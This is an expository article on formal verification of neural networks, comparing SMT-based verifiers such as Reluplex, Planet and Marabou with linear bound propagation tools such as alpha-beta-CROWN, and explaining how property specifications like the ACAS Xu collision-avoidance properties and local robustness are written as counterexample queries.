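# How the move from SMT solving to linear bound propagation changed which neural network properties can be specified

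## Verification queries and the two ways of answering them

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, not just the inputs someone tested. The need is clearest when a network steers a vehicle. The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had tested earlier collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuum of inputs, so it could pass any number of simulations and still give a wrong advisory on an untested input.

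A verifier takes a network and a property, which is a statement that should hold for every input in a given set. It returns a proof that the property holds, an input that breaks it, or no answer within the time limit. The early dedicated verifiers grew out of logic solvers, while the fastest ones today compute bounds on the network's outputs. The two approaches suit different kinds of property, and the difference starts with how one writes a property down.

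### The aircraft networks

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, and the hidden layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to every entry. This function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU node is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. If every node's state were fixed, the whole network would be a single linear function and proofs about it would be easy, but the states change from input to input.

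*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 such networks, which engineers built as a possible replacement for the ACAS Xu lookup table. The networks need less than 3 megabytes of memory, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. The advisories are clear-of-conflict (hold the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

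### From property to query

The standard form of a property, in the account of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, is this, for a network f:

> for all inputs x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

P is the precondition, which marks out the inputs of interest, and Q is the postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. An input breaks the property when P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails. A verifier looks for exactly such an input, so what it receives is the negated property, the counterexample query:

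> is there an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))?

If the query is unsatisfiable, no input violates the property, so the property holds. A satisfiable result means the property fails, and it comes with an input that violates it. VNN-LIB, the field's common text format, supports only queries that ask whether such an input exists, so whoever writes the specification must negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.

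Doing it by hand is where the shape of a property changes, because negation exchanges "and" and "or". Take the third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. The intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system), and the network must never advise clear-of-conflict. Put positively, at least one of the other four scores must be lower than the clear-of-conflict score, which is an "or". The query turns it into a single conjunction of four inequalities:

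> clear-of-conflict ≤ weak left **and** clear-of-conflict ≤ weak right **and** clear-of-conflict ≤ strong left **and** clear-of-conflict ≤ strong right

Their fifth property goes the other way. The intruder is near and approaching from the left, and the network must always advise strong right. Now the postcondition is an "and", since strong right has to beat every rival, and a counterexample needs only one rival that does better:

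> clear-of-conflict < strong right **or** weak left < strong right **or** weak right < strong right **or** strong left < strong right

How a requirement sounds in English is thus a poor guide to the query behind it. "Never advise this" gives a conjunction and "always advise that" gives a disjunction, for scores of this kind anyway. (The choice between < and ≤ matters only for ties. With ≤ in the strong right query, an unsatisfiable result also proves that no other score ever draws level.)

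The disjunctive shape is more common in practice because local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave a classifier's label unchanged, has this shape. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a robustness query for the field's annual competition has to list the ways the classifier can fail, with one alternative for each other class that could score highest. A query for a ten-class classifier therefore lists nine alternatives.

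### Boxes, polytopes and normal forms

The precondition of the head-on property above is a box, meaning that each input has its own lower and upper limit. The property applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960. Where only one limit is given, the input's range supplies the other; a heading, for instance, cannot exceed π. Local robustness usually starts from a box as well, since each pixel may change by at most some ε in either direction.

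Suppose instead that the property should apply only when the intruder is no faster than the ownship. This condition relates two inputs and cuts diagonally through the box, so separate limits on each input cannot express it. A bounded set defined by linear inequalities like this one is a polytope, and every box is a particularly simple polytope.

Some preconditions contain an "or". The sixth property in *Reluplex* requires clear-of-conflict when a distant intruder is at least 0.7 radians off the nose, to the left or to the right, so its precondition is two boxes. The query is a search for a point in either box where at least one of four rival scores beats clear-of-conflict. Apart from the limits that both boxes share, this is an "and" of "or"s, called conjunctive normal form. Pairing each side with each rival gives eight alternatives, each a plain conjunction. The query is then an "or" of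 "and"s, called disjunctive normal form, which the competition uses to state its queries.

Every Boolean combination of inequalities has both forms, but converting between them can make the formula much larger. Ten clauses with four alternatives each expand to more than a million conjunctions. Even a small expansion can contain unnecessary conjunctions. The eighth ACAS Xu property allows two advisories, clear-of-conflict or weak left. A counterexample is an input where some score beats clear-of-conflict and some score beats weak left. Mechanical expansion gives sixteen pairs of inequalities, one of them self-contradictory, but three pairs are enough because one of the other three advisories must beat both.

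### Searching cases and bounding outputs

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides formulas like these using two components. The SAT engine treats each inequality as a true-or-false symbol and searches for truth values that satisfy the formula's logical structure. The theory solver then checks whether the resulting inequalities can all hold at once. For linear inequalities, it can use the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm. If the inequalities conflict, the SAT engine backtracks and tries a different choice of truth values. The search ends when a choice passes the check or none remains.

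An SMT solver can therefore handle an "or" in the property routinely. The network is harder to handle because every ReLU node adds another "or". Each node is either active, with output equal to input, or inactive, with output zero. A naive encoding of 300 nodes leaves up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues report that this explosion happens in practice, and their solver, Reluplex, avoids much of it by postponing the choice between active and inactive.

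A toy network makes the procedure concrete. Let it have one input x and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum, which is just the absolute value of x. The property is that for x between −1 and 1 the output never exceeds 1.5. The query asks for an x in that range with output above 1.5, and there are four cases:

- Only ReLU(x) active: the output is x, which would have to exceed 1.5 while x is at most 1.
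- Only ReLU(−x) active: the output is −x, which fails in the same way at the other end.
- Both active or both inactive: x must be 0, and so is the output.

All four contradict the query, so it is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

Bound propagation first computes an upper bound on the output without splitting into cases. Each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the query, because 2 is more than 1.5. The verifier therefore splits the input range at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the second node is always zero and the output is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first node is always zero and the output is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Plain intervals gave too high a bound because they ignore that the two nodes depend on the same x. Linear bounds, which enclose each node between two linear functions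 of the input, keep that dependence and give a maximum of 1 without any split.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, answers verification queries at scale. The basic task is to show that F(x) is positive everywhere in a box of inputs. The tool computes a linear function that lies below F throughout the box, then finds the linear function's minimum there. If that minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box. Otherwise the tool cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half. A graphics processor can test tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once.

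In bound propagation, the "or" moves from one aircraft advisory requirement to the other. For "always strong right", F is a rival's score minus the strong right score, and all four such differences must be positive, which can be checked separately. For "never clear-of-conflict", at least one rival must beat clear-of-conflict at each point in the box, but it need not be the same rival everywhere. Proving this requirement therefore involves an "or", although its SMT query was a single conjunction, which gave the solver no output cases to choose between.

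A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its class. Case search over a ReLU network is complete because the nodes have finitely many combinations of active and inactive states, and the simplex method can decide each one. A single pass of bound propagation is incomplete because its bounds can be too loose to settle a query, as the bound of 2 was. Branch and bound, which combines bound propagation with splitting, can restore completeness. If the verifier splits on node states, it eventually reaches pieces on which the network is linear, and a linear program can decide those exactly.

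A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle a query only if given enough time. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN runs under a time limit, and the result is inconclusive if the limit passes before the query is settled. Completeness also applies only to a particular class of queries. A tool can be complete for boxes and linear comparisons between outputs but unable to handle any other kind of query.

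The fastest tools have moved from case search to bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best performers in the 2026 competition again combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN came first. Some newer tools still use the older case search. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth of thirteen entrants, keeps an SMT solver's search procedure and uses an enclosure of the network's behaviour to rule out cases.

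### Writing, accepting and proving

Saying that verifiers "cannot handle" a property can mean that the query language cannot express it, that a particular tool rejects the query, or that the tool accepts the query but never finishes. The first problem requires a richer language, the second a better parser or encoding, and the third a stronger algorithm.

The claim that two networks always give similar outputs illustrates a limit of the specification language. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that VNN-LIB, as it stood in 2025, could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express the claim directly, however capable the tool.

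A verifier may not accept a query even if the query is legitimate. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) recount in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and tool developers ended up with mutually incompatible variants. The gaps in support can be very small. For example, Agate, an early-stage verifier in the 2026 competition, entered with a parser that did not support strict inequalities. It could not have handled the strong right query above written with <, but writing the same query with ≤ would have avoided this problem.

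Whether a property can be proved in a reasonable time can change even when its wording does not. The seventh ACAS Xu property requires that the network never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. In 2017, Reluplex could take this property as a query but timed out before answering it. In 2026, the competition ran all ten properties, in 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved every one. But even simple queries can take a long time to prove. The same competition report describes 60,000 local robustness queries on image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. Each query consists of only a box of inputs and a list of rival classes, yet α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of them with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

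## What SMT-based verifiers accepted in theory and in practice

In theory, an SMT solver can decide any Boolean combination of linear inequalities, while bound propagation works best with a box and a few linear output expressions. In practice, SMT-based verifiers had their own input formats and time limits, and at least at first they accepted a considerably narrower range of properties than the logic allows. Comparing bound propagation with the logic alone can therefore overstate what was lost in the move.

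### ReLU as part of the logic

An ordinary SMT solver for linear real arithmetic works with atoms such as 2x − y ≤ 3, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant. It has no symbol for ReLU, so the naive encoding turns every ReLU node into an "or" of two linear cases.

In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues extended the theory with one extra kind of atom, ReLU(x, y), which is true exactly when y = max(0, x). Each hidden node gets two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for after. A network then becomes a conjunction of equations, one for each weighted sum, and ReLU atoms, one for each hidden node.

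The property goes into the same conjunction. For every linear inequality, the solver creates a new variable equal to the weighted sum and bounds that variable. For example, the condition that the intruder is no faster than the ownship, which no box can express, would become b = intruder speed − ownship speed, with b ≤ 0. A polytope therefore needs only one more equation for each inequality that involves more than one variable. Inputs, outputs and hidden nodes are all variables in the same logic, so a single inequality may combine them.

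Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network built like the toy network above, with output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, which breaks the lower limit on the output, so it raises the output to 0.5. The output then no longer equals the sum of the two hidden nodes, so the solver raises the first node's value after the ReLU to 0.5. That node's value before the ReLU is still 0, which violates the ReLU atom, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well and sets x to 0.5 to match. The second node's value before the ReLU must equal −x, so the solver lowers it to −0.5. Every constraint now holds, and the solver never had to choose whether a ReLU was active or inactive.

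Once the solver has repaired the same ReLU pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the node active and one with it inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough, because the resulting tighter bounds fixed the state of all the others.

Reluplex by itself handles only conjunctions. For formulas with disjunctions, Katz and colleagues point to DPLL(T), the standard architecture that couples a SAT engine with a theory solver. Any procedure that decides conjunctions can serve as the theory solver, so Reluplex plus a SAT engine would decide arbitrary formulas.

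The argument is sound, and it is the best reason for calling SMT-based verification expressive, but it concerns what someone could build. The program that Katz and colleagues built consisted of a modified linear programming library, the Reluplex search on top of it, and "a simple SMT core" that managed the splits. They do not describe a language in which a user could enter a formula.

### General solvers and the easiest possible queries

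General-purpose SMT solvers did have such a language. In 2017 Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four of them and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser for linear and mixed-integer problems. They used eight satisfiable queries on two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of four hours. Each query tested only whether one output could reach a given constant.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
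|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

None of these queries contains an "or". The SMT solvers would have accepted any Boolean combination of such inequalities, but they mostly failed on even a single inequality, because the difficulty came from the network. Gurobi's logs support this explanation, since it finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

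Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' results on the lack of direct support for ReLU and the use of exact arithmetic. Reluplex, the first SMT-based verifier to cope with networks of this size, uses floating-point arithmetic instead. This is usually at least ten times faster, but it introduces rounding errors and so gives up some of the rigour that people associate with SMT solvers. Reluplex checked the accumulated error every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. These checks reduced the risk from rounding errors but did not remove it, and Katz and colleagues left a guarantee of soundness to future work.

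### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The properties that mattered to the engineers were harder than those eight queries, and a few had nontrivial Boolean structure. The table gives the form of each counterexample query and Reluplex's result. The hours are totals over the queries it solved.

| | Requirement | Counterexample query | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | One inequality | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
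| 2 | Same situation: clear-of-conflict never has the worst score | "And" of four | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear-of-conflict | "And" of four | 42 | All hold | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never clear-of-conflict | "And" of four | 42 | All hold | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, from the left: strong right | "Or" of four | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
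| 6 | Intruder far away: clear-of-conflict | Either of two boxes, with an "or" of four | 1 | Holds | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | "Or" of two "and"s | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear-of-conflict or weak left | "And" of two "or"s | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | "Or" of four | 1 | Holds | 27.7 |
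| 10 | Intruder far away: clear-of-conflict | "Or" of four | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to the eighth property was a real disagreement with the lookup table, already seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

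Properties 5 to 10 took hours per network, while property 4 took about five minutes. The table doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the "or"s in the queries and how much from the size of the input sets. Property 4 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, while property 6 covers everything from 12,000 to 62,000 feet. Property 1 has the simplest query of all but a large input set, and its 41 solved cases still averaged 2.7 hours each.

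The queries in the evaluation had little Boolean structure to begin with. Of the 171 pairs of a property and a network, 165 involve properties 1 to 4, whose queries contain no "or".

The input sets are even simpler. Nine of the ten are single boxes and the sixth is a pair of boxes, even where the requirement in English compares two inputs. The first two properties concern an intruder that is "significantly slower than the ownship". The formal version sets the ownship's speed at 1,145 feet per second or more and the intruder's at 60 or less. In the fourth, the intruder is moving away at a lower speed than the ownship, and the formal version sets the ownship's speed at 1,000 or more and the intruder's at 700 to 800. Reluplex could have handled the comparison itself with one extra equation, but the properties were written with separate limits on each speed.

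### How an "or" reached the solver

Katz and colleagues do not explain how they ran the six queries that contain an "or". The clearest description of how Reluplex takes properties is in *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), which presents a common front end for thirteen verifiers and lists Reluplex's properties as "hard-coded". Supporting a new type of property meant writing code that mapped it onto the solver's internal structures.

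The released software fits this description. Users of *PLNN verification*, a code repository that also installs Reluplex, compile the solver and then separately compile a folder called check_properties. Because the folder has to be compiled, the properties were probably small programs that set up and started the solver, rather than text files.

For local robustness, there is direct evidence of what such a program could do with an "or". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop paper by the Reluplex team, tested one ACAS Xu network at five input points. The requirement was that no advisory's score changes by ε or more when the input moves by at most δ. A counterexample needs only one of the five scores to change that much, so the query is an "or" with five main alternatives. (Each of these hides another "or", since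 a score can change upwards or downwards.)

The team checked the alternatives first one after another, then in parallel on five machines. For one input point with ε = 0.01, the sequential run took 1,272 seconds and the parallel run took 277. For another point, where the network was not robust, the runs took 7,548 and 785 seconds. Five machines could be more than nine times faster there because the search ends once any alternative is found satisfiable. The sequential run presumably worked through harder alternatives before reaching a satisfiable one.

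The "or" could therefore be handled by a loop around the solver, with one plain conjunction in each round. The ACAS Xu queries most likely ran this way, though the published accounts do not confirm it. A loop is adequate for four or eight alternatives, but it scales badly when a formula expands into thousands of conjunctions. It also repeats work, because each round has to rediscover which nodes are always active or always inactive. In the workshop paper, Katz and colleagues suggest sharing such findings between runs as a future improvement. A full DPLL(T) solver, which handles the whole formula, can reuse information from one alternative when it checks the next.

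Shriver and colleagues also list properties as hard-coded in Neurify, a verifier that combines search with optimisation instead of using SMT. They report having to write code and recompile Neurify for a new linear property. Most of the other verifiers took properties through their own Python or Julia interfaces. The thirteen verifiers supported 30% of the existing benchmarks without the common front end and 74% with it. Part of the gain came from simplifying networks as well as handling properties, but in 2021 the obstacle was still often the front end rather than the verification algorithm.

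### Planet and convex conditions

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet, a close contemporary of Reluplex that combines a SAT solver with a linear programming solver. The SAT solver tentatively fixes the state of one node at a time. Before each new choice, the linear programming solver checks whether the states fixed so far still leave a possible solution.

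For the nodes that are still open, Planet needs a stand-in for ReLU that a linear program can handle. Suppose a node's input c lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. Its output d then satisfies

> d ≥ 0, d ≥ c and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities enclose the bent ReLU line in a triangle. For example, when c is between −1 and 1, the upper edge is (c + 1)/2, so at c = 0 the output may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, although its true value is 0. If the linear program has no solution even with this slack, no choice of the remaining states can give one. Planet then discards all those choices at once, and the SAT solver records the conflict as a new clause. This kind of enclosure is called a linear relaxation, and the bound propagation tools use the same idea.

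Planet also supports max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of several values and are common in image networks. Reluplex could handle them only if they were encoded using many ReLU nodes.

A Planet query is a set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, all of which must hold. Ehlers says that this restriction to conjunctions is for simplicity, and that users can check other formulas by adding an output to the network that is non-negative exactly when the formula holds, then querying that output. This makes any "or" in the formula part of the network, where Planet treats it like any other choice between node states. Planet contains a complete SAT solver, but uses it only for the network and gives users no direct way to add clauses.

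Ehlers describes Reluplex, too, as a tool for checking networks "against convex specifications". A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear inequalities joined by "and" always describe a convex set, while those joined by "or" usually do not, so Ehlers, writing at the time, saw both tools as checking conjunctions.

Within that limit, Planet's experiments included input sets other than boxes. One experiment tested whether noise could make a network with 1,341 nodes classify an image of a handwritten 3 as a 4. The pixels nearest the border stayed fixed throughout. When every other pixel could change by up to 8%, Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that this was impossible. At 12%, it gave no answer within four hours. Ehlers then tried a more realistic model of stains on scanned paper, in which the noise may be strong but may differ by at most 5% between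 neighbouring pixels. This constraint makes the input set a polytope but not a box. Planet proved in about nine minutes that no such noise makes the network classify the 3 as a 4.

The query in the experiment covers a single wrong digit. "The network answers 4" is a conjunction, because the score for 4 has to be higher than each of the other nine. Checking full robustness would have required nine such queries, one for each wrong digit, or an extension of the network.

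The general solvers performed poorly partly because of how people encoded the network for them. In his experiments with Planet, Ehlers ran 500 robustness queries on a small network that predicts collisions between two vehicles, and Yices and Gurobi were again too slow to be practical. When he added Planet's triangle constraints to their input, both improved greatly, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries.

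Users gave Planet their queries as files in the RLV format, which describes both the network and the property. This was already an improvement over having to compile the property. Two later branch-and-bound verifiers, BaB and BaBSB, adopted the format.

### Marabou's growing input language

Marabou began in 2019 as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, and its front end started to let users specify more of what the underlying logic could express. The simplest way to specify a property is in a plain text file, which the user passes on the command line with the network, without rebuilding the solver. Marabou's repository includes such a file for the third ACAS Xu property, for instance.

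The Python interface accepts a wider range of queries. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) shows how to check whether a network's first output can be at most half of its second when the first input is at least 0.1. The user loads the network, adds one constraint for the input and one for the outputs, and starts the solver. The interface accepts constraints on hidden nodes, and users can write the network itself as constraints instead of loading a file. Version 2.0 also reads VNN-LIB.

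Marabou at first supported only linear constraints, ReLU and maximum. Version 2.0 supports twelve types of nonlinear constraint, including disjunctions whose alternatives are conjunctions of linear constraints. Wu and colleagues do not say when support for disjunctions was added, but it was between the first release in 2019 and the description of version 2.0 in 2024.

Disjunctions fit easily into Marabou's search because a ReLU is already a choice between two linear cases, so the search can split on the user's alternatives the same way it splits on nodes. A query is a list of constraints that must all hold, so it can contain several disjunctions. A user can enter the eighth ACAS Xu property as two disjunctions of four alternatives each, without expanding them into sixteen pairs. Any Boolean combination of linear constraints can be written as an "and" of "or"s, so this one constraint type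 lets Marabou cover the Boolean structure that Reluplex was supposed to support through DPLL(T).

Accepting a constraint is still not the same as being able to decide it, and Marabou treats its twelve types quite differently:

| Constraint types | Method in Marabou 2.0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping, disjunction | Complete search through the cases |
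| Sigmoid, tanh | Bounds, with a linear approximation that the solver refines step by step |
| Softmax, product of two variables | Bounds and linear relaxation only |

A user can therefore state a property with a product in it and get no definite answer, however long the solver runs.

Researchers did use the wider language. Wu and colleagues report a study that tested whether users of Decima, a neural scheduler for computing clusters, could get a job scheduled earlier by misreporting the resources it needs. Decima is a graph neural network, which is hard to represent in the standard ONNX file format, so the researchers wrote both the network and the property as constraints in Python. The property held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined and failed for some. Another group looked for infinite loops in a robot's navigation by putting several copies of its controller into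 one query. Others fixed the states of chosen hidden nodes and verified that every input producing those states gets the same prediction.

Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of systems that contain neural networks, uses Marabou as its default verifier. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues report that Vehicle's developers chose Marabou because its syntax is richer and more flexible than that of more specialised verifiers. Three of those developers co-wrote the paper, so the account is first-hand but hardly neutral. It still shows that by 2024 the input language was a practical reason to prefer an SMT-based tool.

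Users who chose Marabou gave up some speed. It came second in the 2023 competition, solving 594 instances to α,β-CROWN's 721. Wu and colleagues note that the gap was widest on larger networks, where α,β-CROWN benefits from graphics processors.

### A rich logic and plain properties

In 2017, SMT solving allowed richer properties in theory than its tools could verify in practice, so the move to bound propagation lost little usable expressiveness. Z3 and Yices accepted arbitrary formulas but could not handle 300 ReLU nodes. Reluplex and Planet could handle networks of roughly that difficulty, but accepted only conjunctions. Users who wanted to check a disjunction called the verifier in a loop or altered the network, and both methods work just as well with a verifier based on bounds. Marabou was the tool that combined a general Boolean input language with competitive speed, but it did so only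 when bound propagation was already taking over.

Demand for more expressive properties was also modest. In the workshop paper, Katz and colleagues consider only linear constraints on inputs and outputs, and remark that many properties of interest seem to fit this form. The benchmarks that Shriver and colleagues collected from the literature support this. ACAS Xu contributes ten properties, and the two image benchmarks of MIPVerify, an optimisation-based tool that accepts only local robustness properties, contribute 10,000 each.

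SMT-based tools also worked better on small boxes, because narrower limits on the inputs let the solver fix more nodes as active or inactive before it has to split. In one of the robustness tests by Katz and colleagues, a proof took 6 seconds when each input could move by 0.01 and 14,560 seconds when it could move by 0.1. Checking two copies of a network over a wide region was possible in principle, but worked only for networks with a few dozen nodes. The preference for small boxes therefore existed before bound propagation became the dominant method.

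The SMT design was easy to extend. For example, Reluplex users could include ReLU constraints in the property as well as in the network. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), they could limit the sum of the absolute changes to an input instead of each change separately, which gives a diamond-shaped set instead of a box. Planet's stain model needed only ordinary linear constraints. In Marabou, developers can add a new piecewise-linear constraint by writing a class with a fixed set of methods, and the rest of the solver handles it like the others.

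By default, Marabou 2.0 runs linear bound propagation at every step of its search, and much of its speed depends on having good bounds. To run the propagation, it must identify a layered network in the constraints it receives, as it did for Decima and for the chained copies of the robot's controller. If it can't, Marabou still accepts the query but has to search without those bounds.

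## Why bound propagation favours boxes and linear output expressions

Bound propagation turns a query into a search for the lowest value of a linear function over the input set. Its speed and most of its restrictions come from how it builds that function and how it finds the minimum. A small example shows the whole calculation. Let a network have two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two output scores:

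> s₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and s₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property requires s₁ ≥ s₂ whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. This holds because x₁ − x₂ is then zero or negative, which makes s₂ zero, and s₁ cannot be negative. The precondition compares two inputs, so an SMT solver can accept it directly, but a box cannot express it.

### The output expression as a last layer

The verifier has to show that y = s₁ − s₂ is never negative. Bounding each score separately and then subtracting loses the fact that both scores depend on the same inputs. The interval bound in the earlier toy network was too loose for the same reason.

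Tools avoid this loss by treating the expression as part of the network. They write its weights as a row, here (1, −1), and stack the rows for all the expressions into a specification matrix C. For the "always strong right" requirement on the aircraft networks, C has four rows, each with a 1 for one rival advisory, a −1 for strong right and zeros elsewhere. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ tool that appends C to the network as an extra layer and bounds that layer's output. A fixed term, such as a margin by which one score must beat another, can go into the new layer's bias vector, as *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shows.

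The new layer only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so a linear function passes through it exactly. The method therefore favours linear output expressions, which add no error beyond what the network's nonlinear nodes cause. A product of two scores would need its own approximation, and the matrix alone cannot express an "or" between two rows.

### One line below each ReLU and one above

Suppose the input z of a ReLU node lies between l and u. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the node is linear there and needs no approximation. Otherwise the node is unstable, and the tool encloses it between two lines:

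> αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that Planet uses. Planet keeps both of the triangle's lower edges and combines them in a linear program, while bound propagation keeps a single lower line through the origin. Any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, because αz is at most zero when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. With one line above and one below, the tool can replace the node with a linear function instead of solving a system of inequalities.

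The basic method, CROWN, chooses the slope by a rule of thumb. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound, with separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds. It can stop at any point because every slope in the range gives a correct bound.

### Substituting backwards

The tool starts from the output expression and works back towards the inputs. For a lower bound on y, a node with a positive weight contributes its lower line and a node with a negative weight contributes its upper line. In the example both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

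> y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ − 1

In a deeper network, the tool repeats this for each layer until only the inputs remain, multiplying by the layer's weights and picking a line for each node by the sign of its coefficient. Coefficients of the same input add up or cancel along the way, so the method accounts for nodes that depend on the same input. Li and colleagues compare the procedure to the backward pass that computes gradients in training, and say that it takes about as long.

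The lines depend on l and u, so the tool needs a range for every ReLU node before it can bound the output. It gets these intermediate bounds by treating each node as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. Each range requires a minimum and a maximum over the input set, so an aircraft network with 300 ReLU nodes could need 600 optimisations before the one that bounds the output. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, reduces this number by first computing interval bounds, which is fast, and then running the more precise procedure only for nodes that remain unstable.

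### The minimum over a box

All these optimisations are easy if the input set is a box, because the limits on one input do not depend on the others. A linear function is lowest when every input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If the box has centre m and half-widths ε₁ to εₙ, then

> minimum of a·x + c = a·m + c − (|a₁|ε₁ + … + |aₙ|εₙ)

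The formula is simple enough for a graphics processor to evaluate in large batches, and it still works after a box is split because each half is also a box.

In the example, the centre is zero and both half-widths are 1, so the minimum is −|α − ½| − |α + ½| − 1. This equals −2 for every α up to ½ and is lower for larger α, so the tool can show only that y ≥ −2. The exact minimum over the square is also −2, but the network reaches it at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which violates the precondition.

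The bound is exact over the square because of a general property of the relaxation. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that, with the best slopes, the two-line relaxation of a ReLU layer loses nothing if the layer's inputs fill a box. Usually the inputs fill only part of the box, and they call the resulting loss geometric loss. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each reach 2, but never at the same time.

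Some other input sets have formulas that are just as quick to compute. The minimum of x₁ + x₂ is −2 over the square, −√2 over the disc of radius 1, and −1 over the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The tool finds each minimum by subtracting a norm of the coefficients from the value at the centre. The norm is the sum of their absolute values for the square, their Euclidean length for the disc, and the largest absolute value for the diamond. Even a polytope with slanted sides, such as the diamond, can therefore have a quick formula if its shape is regular enough.

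Even with a formula for the input set, ordinary bound propagation still gives each node in the hidden layers a separate range. Chiu and colleagues note that the corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a small colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, that factor is about 55. Their method keeps a closer description of each layer's inputs and adapts the bounding lines to it. On five image classifiers, it improved verified accuracy (the share of test images with a proof of correct classification) by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods for Euclidean balls.

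### Adding one inequality

The precondition x₁ ≤ x₂ reduces the square to a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). A simple way to use the precondition is to keep the linear bound computed above and minimise it over the triangle. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, and the bound's values at the three corners are −1 − 2α, 0 and 2α − 1. The best choice is α = 0, which gives y ≥ −1. This improves on −2 but still doesn't prove the property.

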